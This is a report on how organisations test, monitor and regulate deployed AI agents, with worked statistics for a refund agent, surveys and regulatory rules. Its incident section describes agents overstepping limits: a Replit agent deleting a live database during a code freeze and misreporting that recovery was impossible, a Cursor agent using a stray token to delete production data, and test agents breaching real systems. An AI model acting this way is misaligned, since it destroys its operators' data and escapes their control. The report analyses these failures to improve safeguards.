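Suppose the agent makes some kind of mistake, usually a minor one, on 2% of claims, and the shop wants to know if that rate doubles. Every week staff review 400 of the agent's claims, picked at random, and raise an alarm if they find 14 mistakes or more. If the true error rate is *p*, and mistakes are independent, the probability of finding exactly *k* mistakes is

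C(400, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(400 − *k*),

where C(400, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims out of 400. Adding this up for every *k* from 14 to 400 gives the probability of an alarm. At the normal rate of 2%, staff find eight mistakes in an average week, and the alarm goes off in about 3% of weeks. At 4% they find 16 on average, and it goes off in about 73% of weeks. A different threshold gives a different balance.

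| Alarm at | Weeks with an alarm, true rate 2% | True rate 3% | True rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 mistakes | 11% | 54% | 88% |
| 14 mistakes | 3% | 32% | 73% |
| 16 mistakes | 1% | 15% | 54% |

With the alarm at 14, the shop should expect one or two false alarms a year. It has a 93% chance of detecting a doubled error rate within two weeks, and each week of delay adds about 100 mistakes among that week's 5,000 claims. A smaller rise, from 2% to 3%, will probably go unnoticed in any one week, but the chance of at least one alarm within four weeks is 78%.

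At two minutes a claim, the reviews take about 13 hours a week. If a shop reviewed only 100 claims a week to save time and set the alarm at five mistakes, it would have false alarms in 5% of weeks and would catch a doubled mistake rate only 37% of the time.

Serious mistakes need a separate alarm because they are too rare to affect the total much. If the agent normally makes them on 0.2% of claims, an alarm set at four serious mistakes in 400 claims will go off falsely in about 1% of weeks. If the rate rises to 1%, the alarm will go off in 57% of weeks.

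These figures assume that the reviewers notice every mistake. If they notice only four out of five, a true rate of 4% looks like 3.2%, and the chance of an alarm at 14 falls from 73% to 40%. The shop can estimate how many they miss by planting known mistakes, as it did with the clerk who approves refunds. Complaints can't replace the random sample, because customers often complain when the agent refuses a valid claim but seldom when it pays them by mistake.

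The shop should decide in advance what to do when the alarm goes off. It might have the agent draft decisions for staff to send while someone runs the nightly claims and reviews the week's changes. If one of those changes caused the alarm, the shop can roll it back.

### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, began buying and reselling houses in 2018, which required it to forecast their prices. In November 2021, it announced that it would close this business and cut about a quarter of its staff (Zillow Group, 2021). It also reduced the stated value of the houses it held by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

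Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The write-down averaged about $31,000 per house bought. The houses sold brought in about $387,000 each, so if the houses bought were similar, Zillow had overpaid by roughly 8%.

Zillow's chief executive said that house prices had proved far less predictable than expected, but the company's announcement doesn't explain how it had tested its forecasts. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that the difficulty was with forecasts of six months or more. With such a long delay, a company can buy thousands of houses before it learns that its forecasts are too high. Buying more houses doesn't make the errors cancel out, because a wrong forecast for the whole market affects nearly every house in the same direction.

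A cap on unsold houses would have limited the loss however wrong the forecasts were, just as the refund agent's daily cap does. Any cap Zillow had still allowed it to buy three houses for every one it sold. After deciding to close its home-buying business, Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mainly on houses it had yet to buy.

### A warning system for sepsis

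Epic's record systems for American hospitals include a model that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used fixed coefficients and did poorly in independent evaluations. The best known of these appeared in 2021. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several such evaluations.

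Part of that range may come from how the models were evaluated, since some researchers score every prediction and others score each patient once. Hospitals also differ in their patients and in how they record treatment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. The weak point was therefore the operating conditions, because a result from one hospital did not establish that the model would work in another.

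Epic released a second version in November 2022 that learns from each hospital's records. Across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied a lot between hospitals, and many of the warnings were false. This can easily happen when a condition is uncommon. If 50 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and a model flags 40 of them along with 10% of the others, staff will receive 95 false warnings and 40 correct ones. The researchers recommend that every hospital test the model locally and find ways to reduce the number of alerts.

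### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a programming agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system. According to SaaStr's account, Lemkin's team had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze and the warnings were only instructions, and the agent had direct access to the live data because the development and live versions of the application shared one database. Neither account mentions any test of the freeze before Lemkin relied on it.

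The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. A firm in this position should look up the recovery procedure in the supplier's documentation. Ideally, it will already have tested the procedure.

Replit responded by separating the development and live databases, improving its rollback tools and developing a mode in which users can plan with the agent without changing anything. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now cannot modify the live database, which makes this an enforced limit. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because publishing the application also removes any columns or tables that the agent has deleted from the development database. A user who publishes without checking those changes could still lose data.

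A similar deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. An agent in Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, was using Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in *staging*, a separate environment for trying out changes. When some credentials didn't match, the agent deleted a storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased PocketOS's latest backups, which were on the same volume. Both Anysphere and PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules.

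The agent could do this because it found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane says he created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data. He blames Railway, the company that hosted the database, for not offering tokens with narrower access. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

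Railway seems to have tested for this kind of accident, since Crane quotes its chief executive as replying, "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab's explanation suggests why the tests didn't help. If a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, but a deletion through the older programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion and delayed the deletion of backups. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), from Tom's Hardware, reports that Railway recovered the database, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor's maker or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

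A delay on deletions doesn't prevent other kinds of damage. In *Incident Report*, a post on Railway's forum, murphycrews alleges that the company's own agent replaced a user's working credentials and deployed the change without asking. The complaint is unverified, but the 48-hour delay would not have prevented such a change, because overwriting credentials is not a deletion.

In both incidents, the owners asked the agent why it had deleted the data, and news reports quoted its replies as confessions. These replies are poor evidence of what caused the action, because a model generates them afterwards from the text of the conversation. The permissions are better evidence, and they show that each agent could delete live data it did not need to touch for its task.

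Developers have had similar failures in their own tests. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had entered three real organisations' systems because the company had set up its tests wrongly. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during another test in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI specialise in testing AI, yet they relied on barriers that failed. A deployer should therefore test each barrier before trusting it, for example by having a program try to reach a forbidden system and confirming that it fails.

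### How often such failures happen

Published cases can help a firm find limits it has forgotten, but they can't show how common failures are. Ten known deletions might come from a thousand agents with access to live data or from ten million, and nobody has counted the agents. Companies also have little reason to publicise a failure that customers didn't notice, and failures that a safeguard prevented are even less likely to appear. For example, a newspaper is unlikely to report that someone deleted the wrong volume on Railway's website and restored it the next morning.

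Even the published details may be wrong. The OECD keeps a public database of AI incidents, with summaries that it labels as AI-generated. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, but Lemkin recovered his data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, but Railway restored the database. Estimates of the cost of such incidents based on these entries would be too high.

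A firm can get better figures about its own system by recording what its enforced limits block. If the shop's payment software refuses 30 refunds above the cap in a week of 5,000 claims, the shop knows it prevented 30 overpayments and that the agent attempts one on about 0.6% of claims. If the refusals suddenly stop, either the agent has improved or the check is no longer running. The shop can find out which by submitting an unapproved refund of $201 to a dummy account.

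## What surveys and interviews say organisations do

Few firms publish how often their agents fail or what their safeguards block, so most evidence about ordinary practice comes from asking the people who build and buy these systems. Their answers show which methods are common, but are weaker evidence of how well those methods work, because researchers have rarely checked the answers against the systems.

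### Agents already in use

The most detailed study is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users, 14 in full production and six in a final trial. The agents did jobs such as preparing requests for insurance approval and diagnosing faults in software services. They also received 306 responses to an online survey of people who build agents, and took their main survey results from the 86 that concerned systems in production or on trial.

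Four figures from this study are often quoted together, but two come from the survey and two from the interviews.

| Finding | Share | Source | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | survey | about 41 of 60 |
| the team uses models without further training | 70% | interviews | 14 of 20 |
| people check whether outputs are correct | 74% | survey | 23 of 31 |
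| the team has no formal benchmark | 75% | interviews | 15 of 20 |

Respondents could skip any question, so the survey counts are well below 86. Only 31 described how they evaluate their agent, and people who do little evaluation may have been more likely to skip that question. The 74% figure shows only that human checking is common, not that these respondents rely primarily on it, as Pan and colleagues say, because respondents could choose several methods. Of the same respondents, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. The samples are also small. Even if the 20 teams were a random sample, 14 of 20 would be compatible with a true share from 46% to 88%.

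Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up capability to keep control. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had fixed the sequence of work in advance. The insurance agent, for example, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent worked in a *sandbox*, an environment separate from the live system, where software tested its changes before the team adopted them.

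Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One such agent diagnoses faults in a live service and proposes a repair, which engineers then carry out or reject. These teams restricted their agents' permissions more than their capability. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but reported that the agent could still get around those rights when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. The study did not measure how much more the agents could have done with greater freedom.

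The wish for control also affects how teams use models. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models from commercial developers. The teams said fine-tuning takes a lot of work and they have to repeat it when the underlying model changes. Even without fine-tuning, a team fits its prompts, tools and tests to how one model behaves, so a newer, more capable model may break the workflow. Some teams therefore keep old models running alongside new ones, which is sensible if they have tested only the old ones. One team does this with an agent that assists with software development.

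The 15 teams without a benchmark relied on users' comments, monitoring, and *A/B tests*, in which some users get one version of the agent and others get another. An A/B test can show which version users prefer, but it doesn't give a failure rate unless somebody knows the right answers. Two teams had to spend months collecting and labelling data to get those answers. The insurance team often doesn't learn that a decision was wrong until someone loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

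All the interviewed teams that used a language model as a judge also had people review outputs. In two cases, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the responses with low scores plus a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample matters most for assurance, because without it nobody would find mistakes the judge had approved with high confidence.

Pan and colleagues name reliability as the main difficulty in developing agents. They cite their survey, in which 11 of 29 respondents ranked "core technical performance" first among five kinds of challenge. That category also includes speed, growth in the number of users, and computing costs, so it is unclear how many of the 11 were thinking of reliability. The interviews support the conclusion better, because several teams described failures that became more common as tasks grew more complex.

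Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and through events and a course on agents. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They warn against treating their figures as estimates of how common each practice is. The two samples also differ. Only three of the 20 interviewed teams used an outside *framework* (ready-made software for building agents), compared with 61% of the survey respondents who answered that question. Combining the four figures in the table would therefore give a misleading picture of a typical firm.

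All 86 systems had at least reached a trial, which makes it hard to tell whether the restrictions helped them succeed. Research prototypes in the full survey took many more steps before a person intervened. Teams may tighten their limits before release, or tightly limited agents may be the ones that get released. To find out, researchers would need to study failed projects as well.

### Test results that don't point to a repair

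A team can measure its product's failures and still not know what to change. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews held in early 2025 with 19 people who develop products based on language models. Most of them used rented models. Their products included a system that transcribes clinical conversations, a platform that writes personalised mathematics stories, and chatbots that answer employees' questions. The paper identifies ten evaluation practices. The most informal was the "vibe check", where someone tries the product and judges whether the output seems right.

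The study's title refers to a problem these people described. They collected evaluation data but couldn't turn it into improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, from the software that retrieves documents for the model, or from the model itself. Earlier research on machine-learning engineering, which van der Maden and colleagues cite, partly explains the difficulty. The components of such a system depend on one another, so improving one can make another perform worse.

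Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 12 of 300 valid claims. The test shows a 4% failure rate but not the cause. The lookup tool may have returned the dispatch date instead of the delivery date, the prompt may explain the 30-day rule badly, or the model may have misread the customer's message. The shop could rerun the 12 claims with the correct order details entered by hand. If the agent now gets nine of them right, and rerunning the claims without the correction seldom changes its decisions, the lookup probably caused most of those nine errors, and rewording the prompt is unlikely to fix them.

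The researchers argue that informal checks are necessary because language models are unpredictable, and that teams need help making these checks more systematic. Their argument is convincing for qualities such as humour. The team behind Google's NotebookLM, which generates podcasts, found that ordinary rating scales could not capture whether a podcast was entertaining. The argument is less convincing for refunds, where the policy usually gives a right answer. An employee who tries 20 random claims and finds no mistakes has only shown, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 14%.

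Well-resourced firms have these difficulties too. The interview study cites research at Microsoft by Nahar and others, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, which found that manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' effort. Only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% said they chose their measures ad hoc.

### Changes that no person approves

Manual testing takes time, and some firms want automated tests to decide whether an agent may change live software. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports surveys on this question by VentureBeat, a technology news site. In August 2026, 56% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents said their firm already allowed certain changes on automated checks alone, or was working to allow them within a year, compared with 75% in July.

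The 56% is made up of 32% who already allowed such changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were working towards allowing them. August's survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at firms with autonomous agents. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 19-point fall, because even if July's survey had included only 60 such respondents, two random samples with the same underlying share would differ by this much only about 1% of the time.

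But each month's survey drew a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members, not a random sample. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. That increase probably doesn't explain the fall, because these buyers favoured unreviewed changes more than other respondents did in both months, so having more of them should have raised August's figure. Among the buyers alone, the share favouring unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%.

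Other differences between the two groups may still explain some of the fall. The share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month, which seems too fast for ordinary adoption. Plumb interprets the results as a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations, but surveys of two separate groups can't show this. An earlier survey of 157 firms, reported in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), put the share at two-thirds, though it may have counted firms without agents. The safest conclusion is that many firms wanted a person to approve changes in August, and that the trend is uncertain.

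In August, 61% of respondents whose firms test before release said that, within the past year, at least one agent or language-model feature had passed the tests and then failed customers, up from half in the earlier survey. This share can be high even if few of the versions that pass go on to fail, because a firm may release many versions in a year. If 5% of the versions that pass later fail customers, and the failures are independent, a firm that releases 20 versions has a 64% chance of at least one failure. Counts of releases and failures would be more informative.

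### Surveys paid for by vendors

Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), published in the same month, reports much higher trust in agents. Caylent, which sells cloud and AI services, commissioned the survey of 200 senior leaders at large North American companies. Of these leaders, 93.5% found it acceptable for agents to act autonomously in live systems, and 59.5% said their organisations already ran agents that way. VentureBeat's 32% comes from a narrower question, since a firm may let an agent answer customers unsupervised without letting it change software. Caylent's 98% counts everyone who could name some condition under which an agent might make changes on its own, which could include very cautious managers.

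Splunk, which sells monitoring tools and so has an interest in finding that firms cannot keep track of their agents, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports that more than half had no way to measure whether the agents that diagnose their systems' faults were right. Yet 58% said they could reliably tell when a model had invented an answer. If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% gave both answers. Some may have had different systems in mind, but the overlap suggests caution about self-reported ability.

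Dynatrace, another monitoring company, surveyed 919 senior leaders. ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage* reports that people verify about seven in ten decisions made by agents, a figure based on the leaders' answers rather than approval records. In MIT Technology Review Insights' *Putting Agentic Analytics to Work*, which the data company Snowflake publishes on its website, only 24% of 400 executives said their organisations could evaluate all the insights their agents produce. Like the interviews, these surveys suggest that firms find evaluation difficult, but their exact percentages deserve little weight.

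### What financial firms tell their regulators

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in the UK, surveyed 118 firms in 2024. Neither sells monitoring software, so neither had a product to promote. They found that 75% of the firms used AI, and nearly half of those said they had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. These answers are also self-assessments. A firm that has tested its model thoroughly may rate its understanding lower than a firm that has barely tested, because it knows more about what it doesn't understand.

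The two regulators published their next survey in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part, but that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed the full survey. The share of firms using AI was 86%. Part of the rise since 2024 may reflect changes in who took part and what the regulators asked.

Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% (about 84) had deployed agents. Most of these agents recommend actions and leave the decisions to people. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, only 2% of respondents had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. A refund agent that pays customers without approval would therefore be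 unusual among these firms, though a shop's refunds usually involve much smaller sums than a bank's decisions.

Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, a larger share than in 2024. This may make the systems harder to understand fully, because a supplier can keep its model's design and training private. Members of the AI Consortium, a group convened by the regulators, discussed how little control firms may have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Some of the interviewed teams keep an old model running, but a bank may not be able to do this if its supplier withdraws the model.

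The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from regulated firms said the traditional approach of understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer workable for complex models. They wanted risk managers to focus more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. There is a good case for this approach where a firm can enforce the limits in software, but a firm that relies on it and neglects testing will have very little evidence about its system.

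The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA, in its work with firms during 2026, found some that had released automated services to customers without sufficient testing. Others had set up their governance only after deployment, or had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed. These examples are closer to actual practice than questionnaire answers, but they don't show how common each fault is.

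The survey questions do not capture large differences in assurance. Suppose two shops both say that they test their refund agents before release and that a clerk approves large refunds. The first ran the acceptance test described earlier and planted mistakes to check its clerk. The second tried a few dozen claims and has never checked whether its clerk reads the requests. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask how many cases each shop ran, what pass mark it set and how many planted mistakes its clerk caught, then check the answers against the shop's records. Pan and colleagues are pursuing direct audits of deployed systems as a follow-up to their study.

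## What regulators, auditors and insurers accept as proof

Bank examiners, auditors and insurers can ask to see a firm's records, whereas a survey has to rely on the firm's own answers. Their rules and contracts show what they accept as proof that a model works, but finding out whether firms that comply have better models would require comparing them with similar firms that don't.

### Bank models from 2011 to 2026

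American bank regulators asked for evidence about models long before banks used language models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance on *model risk*, the losses a bank may suffer by relying on a wrong or misused model. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017.

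Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, lists three core parts of model validation. *Conceptual soundness* is whether the design, assumptions and data suit the purpose. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what later happened. *Ongoing monitoring* checks that the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

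Suppose a lender's model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 300 do. If defaults were independent, chance would seldom move the total by more than about 30, so the extra 100 would suggest that the model is wrong. But a recession makes many borrowers default together, so the validator has to work out whether the error came from the model or from an assumption about the economy.

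The 2011 guidance also called for *effective challenge*, meaning criticism from people who could get a model changed. It discussed reporting lines and pay in detail, because a validator whose bonus depends on launching a model has a reason to approve it.

In April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts of validation but describes them much more briefly.

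| | 2011 guidance | Guidance of 17 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | assets of $1 billion or more | assets of more than $30 billion |
| Independence of validators | detailed expectations about reporting lines and pay | the rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisation chart |
| Testing methods | detailed procedures, including checks of computer code and of cases where staff overrode the model | left largely to the bank |
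| Generative and agentic AI | not addressed | excluded |
| Effect of ignoring it | banks often treated it as binding | no supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

As an exception to the last row, the agencies can still act against a bank that breaks the law, or whose poor management of model risk leads to unsafe or unsound practices. They won't criticize a bank merely for skipping outcomes analysis, but they can act if skipping it leads to reckless lending.

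If a bank ran the refund agent, most of the system would fall outside the new guidance. The language model is generative AI, which a footnote excludes. The cap in the payment software is also outside the guidance because its definition of a model leaves out fixed rules. A conventional model that scored each claim for fraud would still be covered. For everything else, the agencies expect banks to determine the controls through their general risk management.

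### Why the agencies left agents out

The agencies' stated reason is that generative and agentic models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling as reasons for the revision as a whole. It cites no comparison between banks that followed the old guidance closely and banks that did not, so it doesn't show whether that guidance made models more accurate.

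The American Banker opinion essay *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 guidance suited language models badly but objects to removing it without a replacement. Under that guidance, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it is harder to say who is responsible for the result. The essay adds that weak model governance contributed to the losses of 2008, which explains why regulators wanted the guidance but doesn't show whether it worked.

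A more sympathetic essay, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework and that existing expectations still apply. The pace of change is a good reason not to prescribe a particular test, but a weaker reason not to ask for any test, because a bank can compare an agent's decisions with the right answers whichever model the agent uses. Conceptual soundness is harder to show, since nobody can read the agent's decision rule in its weights.

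In April the agencies promised to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". It was still only planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The FDIC issued a request that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that it concerns examinations of banks' computer systems. The agencies may therefore not have published the promised request yet.

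### What examiners look at

In June, Quartz (2026) reported that examiners were paying particular attention to whether AI tools used data they were not authorized to access. On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) takes its title from the US government's new name for AI.

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and banks do not have to assess themselves against it. Its sixteen components fall under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that the OCC doubts whether conventional validation is enough for systems that change often, give varying outputs or rely on another company's model. The OCC encourages tests with hostile inputs and with similar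 prompts that might produce different behaviour.

A system's risk depends more on what it can do to customers and the bank than on how advanced it is. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the OCC's example: a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC's four illustrative tiers run from tools under full human control to autonomous systems that could seriously harm customers or the bank, but the OCC attaches no scoring formula or fixed set of controls to them.

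The OCC also wants examiners to ask whether human reviewers have the expertise, information, authority and time to reject an action. A person who merely clicks a button may not count. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* also lists tests of the controls, records good enough to reconstruct an agent's important actions, and procedures for suspending the agent. These demands are sensible given the experiments on inattentive reviewers and the deleted databases. But the framework sets no pass marks, so two examiners could reach different verdicts on the same test results. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) likewise describes considerations that examiners may apply rather than standards that a bank can meet.

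Other bank regulators are moving in different directions. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations. *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (Randall, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision wants less oversight of AI at smaller institutions.

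Federal agencies have also proposed looser guidance on suppliers, which matters to any bank that rents its model. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* explains that a bank could accept some remaining risk if reducing it is impractical or there are few alternatives. This guidance would not be enforceable either. It isn't final, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies have extended the comment period.

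### Approving a change before it happens

Medical device makers face stricter rules. In the United States, a company that significantly changes an authorised device normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review it again. A company that retrains its model every few months could have to submit a new application each time. In 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets a company make specified changes without a new application.

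FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 divides a predetermined change control plan for an AI device into three parts. A company that sells a model to warn hospitals about sepsis, for example, would first describe the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on each hospital's recent records. It would then set out a protocol for each change, covering the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the model, the pass marks, and how it will release the update and inform users. To pass, the new version might have to detect at least 80% of sepsis cases while flagging no more than 10% of other patients. Third, the company would assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

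The FDA reviews this plan along with the original device. If a retrained version misses a pass mark, the company cannot release it under the plan. The company also cannot use the plan to turn a sepsis warning for adults into one for children, or into a warning of heart failure, because the device must keep its authorised use. The FDA recommends that the plan cover only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, so "improve the model" would be too vague.

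A protocol should also restrict repeated attempts. Suppose a version that is just too poor to accept has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company retrains the model ten times without improving it, and tests each version on fresh cases, it has a 40% chance of at least one lucky pass, assuming the results are independent. The company could reduce this risk by fixing the number of attempts in advance, or by requiring a second test of any version that passes after earlier failures.

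This is stronger evidence than a promise to monitor, because each change has to pass a test. It doesn't show that devices with such plans perform better than devices whose makers apply for every change. The refund shop could still use the same approach, allowing a new dated version of the model or a small edit to the prompt once it passes a stated test. The shop's management would need to make a new decision before raising the $200 cap or using the agent for furniture claims for the first time.

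### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a *high-risk* system must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. High-risk uses include credit scoring of individuals and the selection of job applicants. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

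The main difference is who checks the plan. The FDA itself reviews a device maker's plan, while the AI Act lets providers of credit-scoring and recruitment systems do the assessment themselves. A developer of recruitment software could therefore write a weak test for its own updates and judge it adequate, although the authorities can inspect its documents later.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum percentage, which is reasonable because an error rate low enough for sorting job applications would be too high for controlling a lift. A buyer can still compare the provider's figure with its own test results. Providers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that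 biased outputs become later training data, as could happen if the shop retrained its agent on wrongly refused claims.

After release, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance systematically. Deployers have their own duties under Article 26:

- They must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
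- Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
- They must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months in most cases, and tell the provider and the authorities if it presents a risk, suspending its use in the meantime.

A deployer can also legally become a provider. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or adapts a general-purpose model to screen job applicants, takes on the provider's duties and can no longer leave the assessment to its supplier.

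None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and moved the start date for uses such as credit and recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the European technical standards were late. Firms that follow these standards are presumed to comply. Nobody can yet measure whether compliance makes these systems more accurate.

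The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because deciding refunds is not on the list of high-risk uses. Customers would still have to be told that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that was obvious.

### An assurance case for the refund agent

Rules like these produce many separate documents, such as test results, access lists and monitoring plans. An *assurance case* is a written argument that uses such documents to show that a system is fit for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written *safety cases*, which are assurance cases about safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual structure. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence* is material that establishes facts, such as a test result. An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the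 claim.

Suppose the American shop, with its 5,000 claims a week, has raised its daily limit from 50 refunds to 500. Its main claim might be that the agent is fit to pay refunds of up to $200 without a person's approval. The shop would argue that the possible loss is capped, that serious mistakes are rare, and that it would soon notice if they became more common. Each of these three points needs its own support.

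| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumptions | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot pay out more than $100,000 in any 24 hours | The payment software is its only route to money and allows at most 500 refunds of $200 | the code, the list of access rights, and trial refunds that the software should refuse | the agent has no other route to money and can't change the rules | a new tool or access right, or a trial refund that goes through |
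| It makes serious mistakes on fewer than 1% of claims | A random sample represents the claims to come | 773 test claims with at most three serious mistakes | new claims resemble the sample, and the staff's answers are right | a change of model, prompt, tools, goods or returns policy |
| The shop would notice a rise in serious mistakes to 1% | Staff check 400 random claims a week and raise an alarm at four serious mistakes | a 92% chance of an alarm within three weeks | reviewers notice every serious mistake | planted mistakes that reviewers miss |

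Writing down the assumptions makes it easier to find the weak ones. For example, if reviewers noticed only four in five serious mistakes, the 92% in the last row would fall to 78%.

The 1% limit in the second row still permits nearly 50 serious mistakes in a week of 5,000 claims. Testing can't determine whether that is acceptable, so somebody with authority over the business has to decide, and the case should record who did.

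Lee and colleagues explain that safety cases traditionally rely on a precise specification and on a system that stays the same after approval. A rented language model has no precise specification and can change after approval, so the shop should include the results of its nightly run of old claims in the evidence.

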